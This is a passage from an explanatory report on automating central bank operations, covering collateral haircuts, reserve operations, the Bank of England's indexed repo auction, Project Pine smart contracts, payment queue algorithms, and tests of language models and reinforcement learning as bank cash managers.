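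Haircuts on one sector's bonds pose a similar problem. A central bank might raise the haircut on property companies' bonds because defaults have increased, or because it wants banks to finance less building. The haircut could be the same in both cases, so software that processes prices and default rates cannot detect whether the central bank has moved from protecting itself to steering credit.

There is still a good argument for automating the change. A formula that the committee adopts before anyone knows which country it will affect is fairer and harder to lobby against than a decision it makes under pressure. Doing nothing is also a policy choice, since leaving a haircut at 4 percent when the risk has doubled favours the issuer. But a uniform formula can produce a change that affects only one country, and the committee will have to defend that change even if it did not foresee it.

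A workable compromise is to let software make small changes that apply to a whole class of bonds. A change would go to the committee if it exceeds one percentage point, falls mainly on one government or industry, or forces banks to find more than a set amount of collateral. The jump from 4 to 10 percent would therefore go to the committee. The limit must also apply to the total change over several months, because otherwise the software could make the same increase in six one-point steps without anyone's approval. The BIS sees some benefit in smart contracts here because they oblige a central bank to state where automation ends and judgement begins, but the bank must still work out where that should be.

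### When advice is already a decision

Danielsson (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argues that software that only advises can become the "decision-maker-in-effect", even though officials keep the right to refuse its advice. In his account, staff hand trusted software more and more of the monitoring and analysis, until they no longer have a picture of their own. They may also be unable to understand the software's internal model of the financial system. In an emergency, it presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, and officials have no grounds for refusing its advice. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that a promise always to keep a human in the loop is usually not credible if AI delivers large enough savings.

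*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) replies that the choice between "human" and "autonomous" is a false one, because people can own an important decision that rests on a great deal of AI analysis. It cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which only 2 percent of AI uses were fully autonomous. But the survey counts formal arrangements, so it does not refute Danielsson's claim that a formal arrangement can conceal who really decides. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) addresses that claim more directly by rating a model's influence separately from the consequences of the decision. In its example of bank loans, the model's influence is high even though a loan officer makes the final decision, and the officer must also be able to pause the system.

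A better reply is that officials have always depended on advice they could not reproduce. A governor cannot recalculate the staff's forecast but can question the forecasters, ask another team and reject the advice. Part of Danielsson's argument also applies less to central banks than to private firms. He and Uthemann argue in a 2025 brief that competition pushes firms to remove people from decisions. A central bank does not lose customers by being slower, but it may still face pressure to automate because it has a budget and trades in markets that may become very fast.

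Each side is right in different circumstances. Suppose a model recommends lending €4.6 billion this morning and the old formula gives €4 billion. The model is only advising, because staff have an hour to compare the two figures and know they will use the formula if they reject the model's. Now suppose a bank is failing on a Sunday night, and a single system that has combined the exposures of forty banks calculates that a €20 billion loan would prevent four more failures. Markets open in three hours and nobody can check the calculation in that time, so the system's output in effect determines the decision, even though the governor will sign it.

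It therefore helps to ask what staff would do if the system produced no answer today. They can reject its advice if they have a usable alternative and have practised using it. Counting rejections is less informative, because staff may be right to accept a good model's advice two hundred times in a row. People may also stop looking for errors even when they could reject the advice, a problem called automation bias. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents weaken the people who are supposed to oversee them.

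Danielsson and Uthemann suggest three remedies: systems from several vendors trained on different data, a stated accuracy for each recommendation, and explanations. In his 2025 slides, Danielsson is more sceptical about explanations, saying that after-the-fact ones are partial and often wrong. A second system gives staff a real alternative, but they need to know what to do when the two disagree. For an auction, the cheapest alternative may be the old formula, if staff keep calculating it every day.

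If staff have no alternative, the central bank should treat the software as having the authority it has in practice and repeat the procedure on that basis. A system for rescue loans would fail at the second step, because there may be no single institution entitled to make the decision. The central bank would then have to pay for a separate analysis, by its own staff or with an independent model, and have it ready before a bank gets into trouble.

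## Automating reserve supply, auctions and collateral

When a central bank supplies reserves, software can calculate how much to lend, which banks get the loans, what price they pay, and how much collateral they must post. India and Britain already use fixed rules for parts of this work, and Project Pine tested smart contracts in a simulated market. The calculations are short enough to do by hand, so the effect of a wrong figure is easy to trace.

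### The size of an operation

Suppose banks need 100 in reserves and hold 96, in billions of any currency, and staff forecast that tax payments will drain 10 by evening. Without an operation banks would end the day with 86, so the central bank lends 14. If *N* is what banks need, *H* is what they hold and *F* is the forecast change in reserves, the operation is

*L* = *N* − (*H* + *F*).

A drain makes *F* negative, and a negative *L* means that the central bank withdraws reserves.

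A data feed could easily reverse the sign of the forecast, because the same tax payments count as +10 for the government's account and −10 for banks' reserves. The program would then calculate 100 − (96 + 10) = −6 and withdraw 6, leaving banks with 90. After the tax payments drained another 10, banks would end the day with 80, which is 20 below the target. The shortfall is twice the forecast because the program leaves the real drain of 10 uncovered and also offsets an inflow of 10 that never arrives. A cap on the size of operations would not stop this one, which is smaller than the correct operation, but checking the forecast against the tax calendar might.

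With reserves scarce, the overnight rate would rise to about the rate on the standing lending facility, because banks would have to borrow the missing 20 there. If the facility costs one percentage point more than the target rate, banks would pay about 550,000 extra for one night. The Bank of England's overnight loans have cost only 0.15 percentage points above Bank Rate, its policy rate, since December 2025, according to its *Report on the Bank’s official market operations March 2025–February 2026* (2026). At that price the same mistake would cost banks about 82,000. Both figures assume that banks have enough spare collateral to borrow another 20. A cheap facility also makes the error harder to notice, because the overnight rate would rise less.

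Some central banks let commercial banks decide how much to borrow in an operation. On November 24, 2026, the ECB lent €28.1 billion for a week at a fixed rate of 2.65 percent and met the bids of all 107 banks in full, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Banken fragen 7,455 Milliarden Euro mehr EZB-Liquidität nach* (2026). The week before, banks had asked for €20.7 billion. Because the bids determine the size of the operation, a reversed sign in the ECB's own forecast would not change it directly, although banks that relied on the published forecast might bid for too little.

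### India's end-of-day sweep

The Reserve Bank of India's sweep also lets banks choose the amount, but they do so in advance. Indian banks must keep balances at the RBI that average a set percentage of their deposits over each fortnight, and normally at least 90 percent of that amount each day. A bank sets its minimum and maximum balances for the sweep with these requirements in mind.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Introduction of Automated Sweep-In and Sweep-Out (ASISO) Facility* (2020) gives examples in crores (one crore is ten million rupees) for a bank that has set a minimum balance of 25,000 and a maximum of 27,000. If the bank ends the day with 24,032.42, the software borrows 968 and brings the balance to 25,000.42. If it ends with 29,005.58, the software deposits 2,005 and leaves 27,000.58. If it ends with 26,025.75, the software neither borrows nor deposits. The software rounds loans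 up and deposits down to a whole crore, so rounding never leaves a bank below its minimum. If the bank is short of securities, the software borrows only as much as they support, which can leave the balance below the minimum.

This rule needs no forecast. It starts from a balance that the RBI itself records, so no outside feed can reverse a sign. But the limits can go out of date because they stay in force every day, including Sundays, until the bank changes them. In December 2024 the RBI cut the requirement from 4.5 to 4 percent of deposits, in two steps. A bank that had set its minimum to match an old requirement of 25,000 crore and forgot to lower it would have kept about 2,800 crore more than it needed, without earning interest on the excess. Under its terms, the RBI is not responsible if a bank misses its requirement because it used the sweep.

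The RBI originally introduced the sweep because of the pandemic, and banks have kept using it since. *Daily Reserves Maintenance Behaviour of Banks* (Kumar, Senapati and Das, 2024) compares banks' daily balances, as a percentage of what they had to hold, before and after the launch. The standard deviation fell from 3.6 to 2.6, and the average also fell, as one would expect if banks no longer had to guess how much to keep for late payments. But India also introduced round-the-clock payments, and the RBI changed the daily minimum more than once, which the same study found was associated with changes in volatility. The sweep may therefore explain only part of the declines.

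Deccan Herald's *RBI's reserve maintenance system for banks failed on Tuesday, say traders* (2024) reports that the system went down on June 11, 2024, and the RBI neither debited nor credited banks' funds. According to the article, treasury officials called it the first such failure in nearly four years, and a trader said the next day that transactions were going through again. One failure in nearly four years is a good record for software that runs every night without human intervention. The failure was fairly harmless for the RBI because no money went to the wrong place, but it was more harmful for any bank that was short of funds that evening and had counted on the loan.

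### An auction that grows with demand

The Bank of England uses a more elaborate rule to lend reserves for six months. According to its *Indexed Long-Term Repo Facility*, it holds an auction every Tuesday between 10:00 and 10:30. It accepts three levels of collateral, from Level A, the easiest to sell, to Level C, the hardest. Economists call this a product-mix auction because it sells several related products at once, in this case loans against different collateral. The Bank does not have to decide beforehand exactly how much to lend against each level.

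Each bidder submits an amount, a level of collateral and the highest spread over Bank Rate it will pay, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Before the auction, the Bank draws up supply curves that set out how much it will lend at each spread. Software then finds the spreads at which the bids match the supply. For a given level of collateral, every successful bidder pays the same spread, even if it bid more. Those that bid exactly that spread may receive only part of what they asked for.

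For example, a central bank auctions loans against two kinds of collateral, government bonds and pools of mortgages. It offers £8 billion at its minimum spreads of 3 basis points for bonds and 15 for mortgages, with £3 billion of the total set aside for mortgages. For every 5 basis points that banks borrowing against mortgages pay above the minimum, it offers them another £1 billion and enlarges the auction by the same amount. Banks bid for £5 billion against bonds at 5 basis points. Three other banks bid for £2 billion each against mortgages: bank X at 40 basis points, bank Y at 30 and bank Z at 15.

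| Spread on mortgages (basis points) | Banks want (£ billion) | Central bank offers (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | 4 | 6 |

The two amounts match at 20 basis points. Banks X and Y get £2 billion each and pay 20, and bank Z gets nothing. The bond bids fit within the remaining £5 billion, so those banks pay the minimum of 3, although they offered 5. The central bank lends £9 billion in total. If it had fixed the mortgage share at £3 billion, the spread would have risen to 30 and bank Y would have received half of what it wanted.

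The example merges two steps that the Bank of England keeps separate, using one curve to set the total and others to divide it among the three levels. The current settings date mostly from June 17, 2025, when the Bank of England's *Market notice* raised the maximum size of an auction from £25 billion to £35 billion and the amount on offer at minimum spreads from £5 billion to £8 billion, of which £3.2 billion is for Level C and £0.8 billion for Level B. The notice also made the supply curve less steep. The minimum spreads are 3, 5 and 15 basis points for Levels A, B and C. The Level A minimum was zero until November 17, 2025, when the increase announced in the Bank of England's *Update to Level A pricing in the Indexed Long-Term Repo Operation* (2025) took effect. The annual report of June 2026 lists no later change.

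Any unused share for weaker collateral passes to stronger collateral, but not the reverse. If no one bids against Levels B and C, the whole £8 billion can go to Level A. If no one bids against Level A and banks bid for £8 billion at minimum spreads against Levels B and C, the Bank lends only £4 billion. Banks that want to borrow more against weaker collateral have to bid higher spreads, and in an extreme case they could take the entire auction.

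The Bank of England's *Using the ILTR* (2025) illustrates how the auction handles a rush for reserves with a hypothetical month in which banks want £48 billion. If they bid for £12 billion in each of four auctions, they get all of it and pay 3, 10 and 21 basis points for the three levels of collateral. If they instead bid for £33 billion in a single week at the same spreads, they get only £21 billion and pay 8, 20 and 35. The auction stays below its £35 billion maximum because supply grows only as far as banks are willing to pay for it. In a crisis, they would presumably bid much higher. The Bank also has a separate facility that its officials can activate at any time, on terms they choose.

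The pricing rule gives banks little reason to bid below what the money is worth to them. In another of the Bank's examples, a firm keeps bidding at the minimum while others raise their demand. It gets its loan against Level A collateral but nothing against Levels B and C. When it raises its bids by 5 to 10 basis points, it gets everything it asked for, at spreads below its bids. The Bank warns against using past clearing spreads as a guide, but a simple bidding program at a commercial bank might do so.

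The Bank of England reports that lending through the auction rose from £9.5 billion to £69.9 billion in the year to February 2026, and the number of firms with loans rose from 43 to 79. The upper part of the supply curve may still have had little use. The Bank counts 24 auctions in six months, so £69.9 billion of six-month loans comes to about £2.9 billion per auction, well under the £8 billion available at minimum spreads. Some weeks may have been busier than this average, but the growth in lending is better evidence that banks will use the auction than that the supply curves suit a week of heavy demand.

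On the day of the auction, the software only applies curves that officials have already set. Officials decided how much more it should cost to borrow against weak collateral and how quickly supply should grow. A mistake in a curve would be harder to spot than a misplaced decimal point in a single order, because the auction would still clear and every bidder would still pay the same spread. The £35 billion maximum limits how much the central bank could lend in a week because of such a mistake.

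### How Project Pine's contracts make a loan

The Bank of England's auction handles collateral through a separate process. Project Pine combined the loan and its collateral in a single set of smart contracts. The team assumed that banks' reserves, government bonds and other securities would in future all exist as tokens (digital records of ownership) on a shared ledger. Advisers from seven central banks helped set the project's requirements, and the BIS lists it as concluded.

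The toolkit has these parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Factory | Creates a new lending facility from the terms the central bank chooses. It is an ordinary program and not itself a smart contract |
| Facility contract | Receives requests for loans and checks them |
| Exchange contract | Records one loan to one bank |
| Collateral pool contract | Holds the assets a bank has pledged and issues collateral calls |
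| Pricing contract | Supplies the market value of the assets |
| Eligibility and haircut contract | Lists which assets count and what haircut each carries |
| Interest contract | Calculates the interest on reserves every second |

To open a facility, officials choose what it lends, the interest rate, the length of the loans, the collateral and the banks that may use it. They can change any of these later. After that, a loan takes three steps:

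1. A bank asks the facility contract for an amount and submits a collateral pool contract.
2. The facility contract checks that the bank has access, that the pool uses the central bank's own pricing and haircut contracts, and that the assets are worth enough after haircuts.
3. If everything is in order, the facility contract creates an exchange contract with the terms of the loan. The bank accepts the terms by pledging its pool to that contract.

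The pricing check in the second step prevents a bank from submitting a pool that takes its prices from a more generous source than the central bank's. The facility makes a separate exchange contract for every bank and every loan, so a daily operation with 50 borrowers creates 50 new contracts a day.

The contracts keep running after the loan is made. In Pine, the pricing contract revalued the collateral every second, and haircut changes also applied to existing loans. Banks could swap assets as long as the pool remained large enough. If the pool's value fell too far, the pool contract issued a collateral call. The central bank could set the call to trigger when the collateral no longer covered the loan, or 3 or 5 percent before that point.

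The BIS describes collateral management as the only automation in the Pine toolkit, so Pine automates less than its subject might suggest. The BIS expects only a modest gain from it, because many central banks have already automated their collateral work and smart contracts add little to what existing technology can do. It sees the largest benefit in opening or changing a facility almost instantly, but this is possible only if the factory already has a setting for the change. An unanticipated type of loan would need new code.

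### What the simulations tested

The project tested the toolkit in ten hypothetical scenarios, according to the BIS's *Joint study explores feasibility of central bank operations* (2025). They included rising and falling interest rates, large purchases of securities and strained markets, with inputs based on past events. Each scenario ran for ten minutes, in 240 steps of two and a half seconds, but could represent one day or two years. At each step, the simulation gave the participants new information, such as a fall in bond prices. They then acted, and the system recorded the results.

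The participants were small programs that acted as the central bank, commercial banks and issuers of debt. They followed a strict script in early tests and simple rules in later ones, such as a formula for how much to hold in reserves. None of them learned or adapted. The number of commercial banks and other borrowers ranged from six to sixty.

The BIS describes a stress scenario with six banks, scarce reserves, a target rate of 6 percent and an index of government bond prices at about 92. At 1 pm the banks borrow reserves for a day against government bonds. After bad news that evening, the index falls to 80 by 7 pm, and the contracts are issuing collateral calls, which the banks meet. By 9 pm the index is at about 72, the overnight rate is climbing past 10 percent, and some banks are struggling to meet their calls.

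Between 9:30 pm and midnight the central bank removes the haircut on government bonds and lowers the rates on its facilities. This has little effect, partly because the haircut had been only 0.5 percent. Removing it gave borrowers back about half a percent of the bonds' value, after a price fall of 22 percent. At 1 am the banks pledge their loan portfolios to borrow more government bonds from the central bank, and use the bonds to meet the calls. At 5 am, with the index near 66 and the overnight rate above 11 percent, the central bank opens a new facility that lends reserves directly against loan portfolios. The rate falls to 9 percent by 9 am and to just over 6 percent by 5:30 pm, when the index is at 76.

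Every change took effect as soon as the central bank made it, which is good evidence that the code worked and that several contracts could operate together under pressure. The tests provide no evidence that the new facility would have calmed a real market, because the whole scenario, including the recovery after 5 am, followed a prepared data set. Eight simulated hours passed between the first signs of trouble at the banks and the introduction of the facility that helped them. Faster execution would not have shortened this delay, because in a real crisis the time would be spent on analysis, argument and legal work. The BIS acknowledges that these hurdles would remain, and the tests did not include them.

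The lack of adaptive participants is probably the largest gap. Unlike a scripted program, a real bank that knew a collateral call was coming might sell bonds before the others did, or hold on to reserves it would normally lend. It might also learn how the central bank's contracts react to prices and trade accordingly. Pine also excluded foreign-currency operations and financial stability tools, although the facility that opened at 5 am looks much like one. The team tested the contracts on an ordinary open-source platform and assumed that the ledger would be large, secure and private enough for a whole financial system.

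### Contracts that act on a wrong price

A smart contract can act on wrong data from outside its ledger. This is called the oracle problem, after the "oracles" that supply such data. For example, a bank might have borrowed 95 against bonds worth 100, with a 5 percent haircut. If the price feed delivers 10 instead of 100, the contract values the collateral at 9.5 and calls for another 85.5. Every other bank that has pledged the same bond receives a similar call within about a second.

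Banks would complain about a price that is too low, but they may not report one that is too high. Suppose a bank has borrowed 95 and the feed delivers a price of 200 instead of 100. The bank then needs to leave only half of its bonds in the pool and can exchange or remove the rest. When someone corrects the price, the remaining bonds support a loan of only 47.5. The central bank can call for the difference, but if the bank fails first, the central bank may no longer have good collateral to cover it.

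The BIS discusses the oracle problem in connection with decentralised finance (DeFi), which runs lending and trading on public blockchains with no bank in the middle. DeFi users have to worry that whoever supplies the price is dishonest, and they often combine several suppliers. The BIS sees no such problem in Pine because the central bank supplies the price and the borrowers trust it. But even an honest central bank can pass on a faulty price, particularly if it buys its data from a vendor, and the borrowers' trust makes it less likely that anyone has a second source to compare.

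The BIS warns that the connection to the price feed could fail or be hit by a cyberattack. Its warning about errors spreading across the whole ledger also applies here, because all the collateral pools take their prices from the same contract. The central bank can correct any contract in the toolkit immediately, whereas changing a contract in DeFi can require the agreement of many users. But some banks may already have acted on a mistaken margin call by then. The BIS describes no test in which the price feed was wrong, so Pine provides little evidence of how far such an error would spread before someone stopped it.

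### Collateral calls in a falling market

Even when prices are correct, automatic haircut increases can make collateral calls larger. In the same example, a loan of 95 is backed by bonds worth 100, with a haircut of 5 percent. If the bonds lose 4 percent, they are worth 96 and support a loan of 96 × 0.95 = 91.2, so the bank receives a call for 3.8. If software also raises the haircut to 8 percent because the price has become more volatile, the bonds support only 96 × 0.92 = 88.3, and the call rises to about 6.7, of which the higher haircut accounts for 2.9.

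If the bank has spare bonds, it can meet the call by pledging about 7.3 of them (7.3 less 8 percent is 6.7), which does not affect the market. If it has none, it may have to sell assets for cash, and so may other banks with similar bonds.

Suppose the first calls force banks to sell an amount *c*, and every 1 they sell lowers the lending value of the pledged collateral by *m*. The first sales then cause new calls of *mc*, those cause calls of *m*²*c*, and so on. If *m* is less than 1, total sales come to

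*c* + *mc* + *m*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *m*).

In a market with many buyers, *m* is close to zero and sales barely exceed the first call. If *m* is one half, a call of 6.7 leads to total sales of 13.4, compared with 7.6 if the haircut had stayed at 5 percent. If *m* reaches 1, sales continue until banks run out of assets or somebody intervenes. A rule that raises the haircut after every price fall increases both *c* and *m*. The formula is simplified, because *m* changes as buyers appear or withdraw, but it shows why the same rule can be harmless in one market and dangerous in another.

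Calls can also reduce the supply of reserves. When a bank repays 6.7 of its loan, it pays in reserves, so the total held by all banks falls by 6.7. If reserves are scarce, the overnight rate rises just as banks are looking for cash. A program that sizes the day's operation needs to account for these repayments, but a calculation made in the morning will not include them.

Central banks can help keep calls for more collateral from forcing banks to sell assets by setting haircuts high enough in calm times. The Bank of England says it sets them to withstand a severe stress, and its basic haircuts run from 0.5 to 16.5 percent for government bonds and from 15 to 57 percent for pools of loans. It still reserves the right to add to the haircut on any security at any time, even on an existing loan, according to its *Changes to collateral eligibility in the Sterling Monetary Framework* (2026). Central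 banks can also have banks deliver more collateral than they need. At the end of February 2026, the collateral that firms had placed with the Bank of England could have supported another £464 billion of lending, on top of the £213 billion in use. Most firms could therefore presumably meet a call without selling anything, although the total doesn't show how many have little to spare.

Frequent valuation can also trigger margin calls over brief price drops. If a bond drops 4 percent at 10:00 and recovers by 10:05, a system that values collateral once a day may never make a call. A system like Pine's makes one within seconds, and a bank that sells bonds to meet it sells at the low price. Second-by-second pricing protects the central bank from a few hours of exposure, but that protection may matter little when the borrower is a sound bank.

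In Pine's stress scenario, the central bank lowered the haircut as prices fell, to give banks more room. A rule that ties haircuts to volatility would have raised it. Either may be reasonable, depending on whether the central bank is more worried about its own losses or about the market, and none of Pine's contracts automated that choice. The contracts also don't sell a defaulting bank's collateral automatically, unlike many DeFi contracts. An automatic sale in the scenario would have put the struggling banks' bonds on the market at about 9 pm, with the index at 72 and falling. Under Pine, an official has to decide whether to give the bank more time, take other collateral or declare a default. Because the contracts make margin calls around the clock, the official may have to decide in the middle of the night.

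## Automating payment and cash management

The collateral that banks pledge to the central bank also secures the credit they use to make payments during the day. Banks cannot use pledged collateral elsewhere, so they would rather pay with money that other banks have just sent them. The central bank runs the queue in its RTGS system and can automate the choice of which waiting payments to settle. Commercial banks' cash managers decide how much liquidity to set aside in the morning and when to send each payment, and the banks can automate this work. Most published AI experiments concern these decisions by commercial banks, which matter to the central bank because its system can settle only the payments that banks have sent.

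### Paying now or waiting

Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that equal and opposite payments in an RTGS system do not cancel out, even if two banks submit them at the same instant. Each bank needs the full amount for its own payment. Paying early uses up a bank's reserves but gives the recipient money for its own payments, while waiting saves reserves but delays everyone counting on the payment.

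Suppose banks A and B each owe the other €100 million today. Setting aside that much for the day costs a bank €4,000, and keeping customers waiting until the afternoon costs it €3,000. If A pays in the morning, B can wait and then use that money to pay A. If both wait, both must still obtain the money in the afternoon.

| | B pays in the morning | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays in the morning** | A €4,000, B €4,000 | A €4,000, B €3,000 |
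| **A waits** | A €3,000, B €4,000 | A €7,000, B €7,000 |

The two banks' combined cost is lowest, at €7,000, when one pays early and the other waits, but each would prefer to be the one that waits. If waiting cost €5,000, both would pay in the morning. The central bank cannot see what waiting costs each bank, which makes it hard to predict how banks will respond to a change in the price of credit.

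### How a queue algorithm ends gridlock

Waiting can stop payments altogether, a situation called gridlock. Suppose bank A owes bank B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes A 10. Each holds 2 and cannot borrow. If the system tries the payments one at a time, none settles, because no bank has 10.

A queue algorithm considers the three payments as a group. For each bank it takes the balance, adds the incoming payment and subtracts the outgoing one, which gives 2 + 10 − 10 = 2. No bank would be overdrawn, so the algorithm settles all three payments at the same moment, each for its full amount. The banks still hold 2 each. In general, a group of payments can settle together if, for every bank,

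balance + incoming payments − outgoing payments ≥ 0.

If A also owed 5 to a fourth bank, the whole group would fail, since A would end at 2 + 10 − 15 = −3. The algorithm could leave out the payment of 5 and settle the other three. With a long queue it can't try every combination, because 40 payments can form about a trillion groups. It needs a shortcut, such as starting with the whole queue and removing payments owed by any bank that would be overdrawn. People have to decide which payments it removes first, and that choice determines which banks' customers wait.

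No algorithm can settle payments if the money is really missing. If C owed A nothing, A would have 2 and need 10, so it would have to borrow 8 to pay B, and B could then pay C.

By the criteria for choosing what to automate, a queue algorithm is a good candidate for running without human intervention. Its objective is clear, it must run within seconds, and it settles only payments that banks have already ordered, so a poor choice will usually delay a payment rather than send money to the wrong place.

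It cannot act on payments that banks have not submitted, though. If A holds back its payment to B, the central bank's queue contains only B's payment to C and C's payment to A. B would end at 2 − 10 = −8, so neither payment settles. A's caution has blocked two other banks' payments, and the central bank cannot see why because A's payment is not in the queue.

### A language model as cash manager

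Commercial banks already use fixed rules for small, non-urgent payments. Iñaki Aldasoro of the BIS and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada tested whether a general-purpose language model could handle decisions that need more judgement. Both institutions published the study, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, in November 2025. The economists used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, through the ChatGPT website with its default settings. They told it to act as a bank's cash manager, described a situation in a few sentences and asked what it would do. They ran each of three prompts ten times, in a new session each time, and counted how often the model repeated its usual answer. A high score therefore means the model was consistent, even if its usual answer wasn't the best one.

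The simplest prompt gave the model $10 to spend, two pending payments of $1 each, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", or raised the amounts to thousands, millions or billions. When they stated a probability for the urgent payment and lowered it from 50 percent, the model still delayed both payments in every run at 0.5 percent, in nine of ten at 0.25 percent and in seven of ten at 0.1 percent.

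Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive in these answers. But the prompt did not state what a delay costs, and the best choice depends on that. Holding back the two small payments delays $2 for certain. Sending them leaves $8, so if the urgent payment arrives, the bank must delay $10. If *p* is the probability of the urgent payment, *u* the cost of delaying an urgent dollar and *d* the cost of delaying an ordinary one, and the bank can neither borrow nor expect other income, waiting is cheaper when

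10 · *p* · *u* > 2 · *d*.

If an urgent payment has a 50 percent chance of arriving, delaying ordinary payments makes sense even if an urgent dollar costs only half as much to delay as an ordinary one. If the chance is 0.5 percent, delaying them makes sense only if an urgent dollar costs more than 40 times as much to delay. Some payments are that urgent, but a model that gives the same answer in both cases may be giving little weight to the probability.

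Another prompt added possible incoming money. The model again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There was a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next. In nine of ten runs, the model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment. In the other run, it held both.

Aldasoro and Desai concede that the usual answer, sending the $1 payment, was "not fully optimal". It leaves the bank with $9, or $11 if the incoming $2 arrives. Sending the $2 payment instead leaves $8, or $10 if the incoming money arrives. The bank needs that money to make the urgent payment in both cases, so both choices carry the same 5 percent risk of failure, but sending $2 gets twice as much paid. The bank was certain to have enough for the urgent payment only in the one run that counted as a deviation.

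The model also gave its usual answer when the chance of receiving the $2 was only 10 percent. At that probability, sending $1 creates a 45 percent risk that the bank cannot make the urgent payment. In the simpler prompt, the model held everything back to avoid a risk of 0.5 percent.

The hardest prompt stated most of the costs. The model had to decide how much money to set aside before the day began, at a cost of 1.5 percent. In the first period, it had a $5 payment to make, with a delay cost of 1 percent, and a 99 percent chance of receiving $5. In the second, it had a 90 percent chance of facing an urgent $10 payment, with a delay cost of 1.5 percent, and again a 99 percent chance of receiving $5. In the third, it had to borrow to cover anything still unpaid, at a rate above 1.5 percent. The model set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two.

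The usual answer was a good one this time. Setting aside $5 costs 7.5 cents and is enough if both incoming payments arrive, while setting aside $10 would cost 15 cents to guard against an unlikely shortfall. But the published summary of the model's reasoning put the chance of having to borrow too low, at about 0.045 percent, because it counted only the case where both incoming payments fail. If the urgent payment arrives, one failure is enough to leave the bank short, so the chance is about 1.8 percent, or 40 times as high. An employee who checked only the recommendation would have missed this error, which did not change the best choice here but could if borrowing were very expensive.

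Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, which ran on the newer GPT-5, open an online form and answer multiple-choice questions about cash management. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form by itself and tended to ask for a human when an instruction looked suspicious. Aldasoro and Desai describe its answers as fast and logically consistent but do not report a score.

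### From a recommendation to a payment

The experiments show that a general-purpose model can understand a short description of a payment problem and usually give a reasonable answer, but they are weak evidence that it could manage a bank's cash. Even a model that changed its answer in a quarter of cases would have about a 6 percent chance of giving ten matching answers in a row. The problem consisted of only a few payments and stated probabilities, whereas a real cash manager has to estimate the probabilities from past payments and may have hundreds of payments waiting. The model also moved no money, and Aldasoro and Desai place most of their tests at the second of five levels of autonomy, where the software only advises.

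Checks of the main prompts with GPT-5 gave consistent results, and newer models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But better arithmetic would not help a model determine what a delay costs a particular bank. The bank has to supply that figure, or the model will act on an assumption that nobody has approved.

In a policy brief on the same work, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with low-risk tasks, such as queues of non-urgent payments. They also want human oversight, rigorous testing, records that auditors can check, protection against cyberattacks and a fallback. In their paper, they warn that staff may lose the skills needed to take over, and that banks may come to depend on a few suppliers.

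The IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which AI interprets what the user wants and plans the payment, but fixed rules govern authorisation and settlement. This is because a language model can give different answers to identical prompts, while a payment system has to apply its rules the same way every time. In a bank's treasury, an agent could propose sending twelve payments worth €300 million, and ordinary software would reject the list if it exceeded the bank's hourly limit. This check would stop the agent from sending too much but not from sending too little, which is the more likely problem with a cautious cash manager.

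Davidovic and Tourpe also cite the BIS for the claim that AI agents can independently manage liquidity (the money a bank has available for payments) and prioritise payments in RTGS systems. If they mean these experiments, they overstate the result, because the model gave advice about imaginary payments.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Desai has continued the work with other researchers. Their paper for a payments and settlement conference, *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026), examines how several agents affect one another.

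### Simulated banks that learn by trial and error

In earlier research published by the Bank of Canada in February 2021, Castro and colleagues, including a researcher at Google, used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those with the lowest cost. They simulated two banks, each with its own small neural network. Every morning each bank chose how much of its collateral to convert into reserves, in steps of 5 percent. Each dollar converted cost 0.1, each dollar of delayed payments cost 0.2 per period, and each dollar borrowed from the central bank at the end of the day cost 0.4. Neither program received information that the other bank was also learning.

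The researchers first tested the method on a two-period day for which they could calculate the best choices. Bank A owed nothing in the first period and 0.15 of its collateral in the second, while bank B owed 0.15 of its collateral in the first and 0.05 in the second. B had to set aside 0.20, because A's payment would arrive too late to help. The cheapest choice for A was to set aside nothing and pay with the money it received from B. Within 50 simulated days, both programs had learned choices close to these.

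The larger test divided the day into twelve hours and used real payments between two Canadian banks on 380 business days from January 2018 to August 2019. Both simulated banks began by setting aside about half their collateral and learned to set aside less. Their costs fell until about the 60th of 100 training rounds, then levelled off. But across 50 repetitions, their choices did not settle on a single amount, probably because the banks were adapting to each other at the same time.

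The researchers had to assume the cost of delay because they could not observe it. When they set this cost below the cost of reserves, the bank with smaller payments learned to set aside fewer reserves and wait for the other bank's money. The model also left out the market in which banks lend reserves to each other, and it let banks split payments, which real systems usually do not allow.

In slides from October 2021, Castro and colleagues relaxed the assumption that payments can be split. Over three periods, one simulated bank learned how much money to set aside and when to pay, while the other followed a fixed pattern. When a large payment that it could not split was due in the second period, the learning bank held back some money in the first. o3 showed similar caution, but here the researchers had assigned a cost to delay and could calculate whether holding back was worthwhile.

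This is the main advantage of reinforcement learning for a central bank that wants to test a system before trusting it. The main drawback is that the program has to learn in a simulator, because a bank can't let it experiment with customers' payments for a hundred days, and what it learns is only as good as the simulator. Castro and colleagues intended their programs mainly for studying how banks behave and helping to design payment systems. They also expected banks to try similar algorithms in their own cash management.

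### When banks use the same model

In the example with two banks, the cheapest outcome requires them to act differently. If both use the same cash management program, and it predicts from past data that the other bank will pay in the morning, both will wait, at a cost of €7,000 each. The total of €14,000 is twice the minimum. Two programs that follow the same rule on the same information cannot take different roles unless something distinguishes them, such as a random draw or an agreed order.

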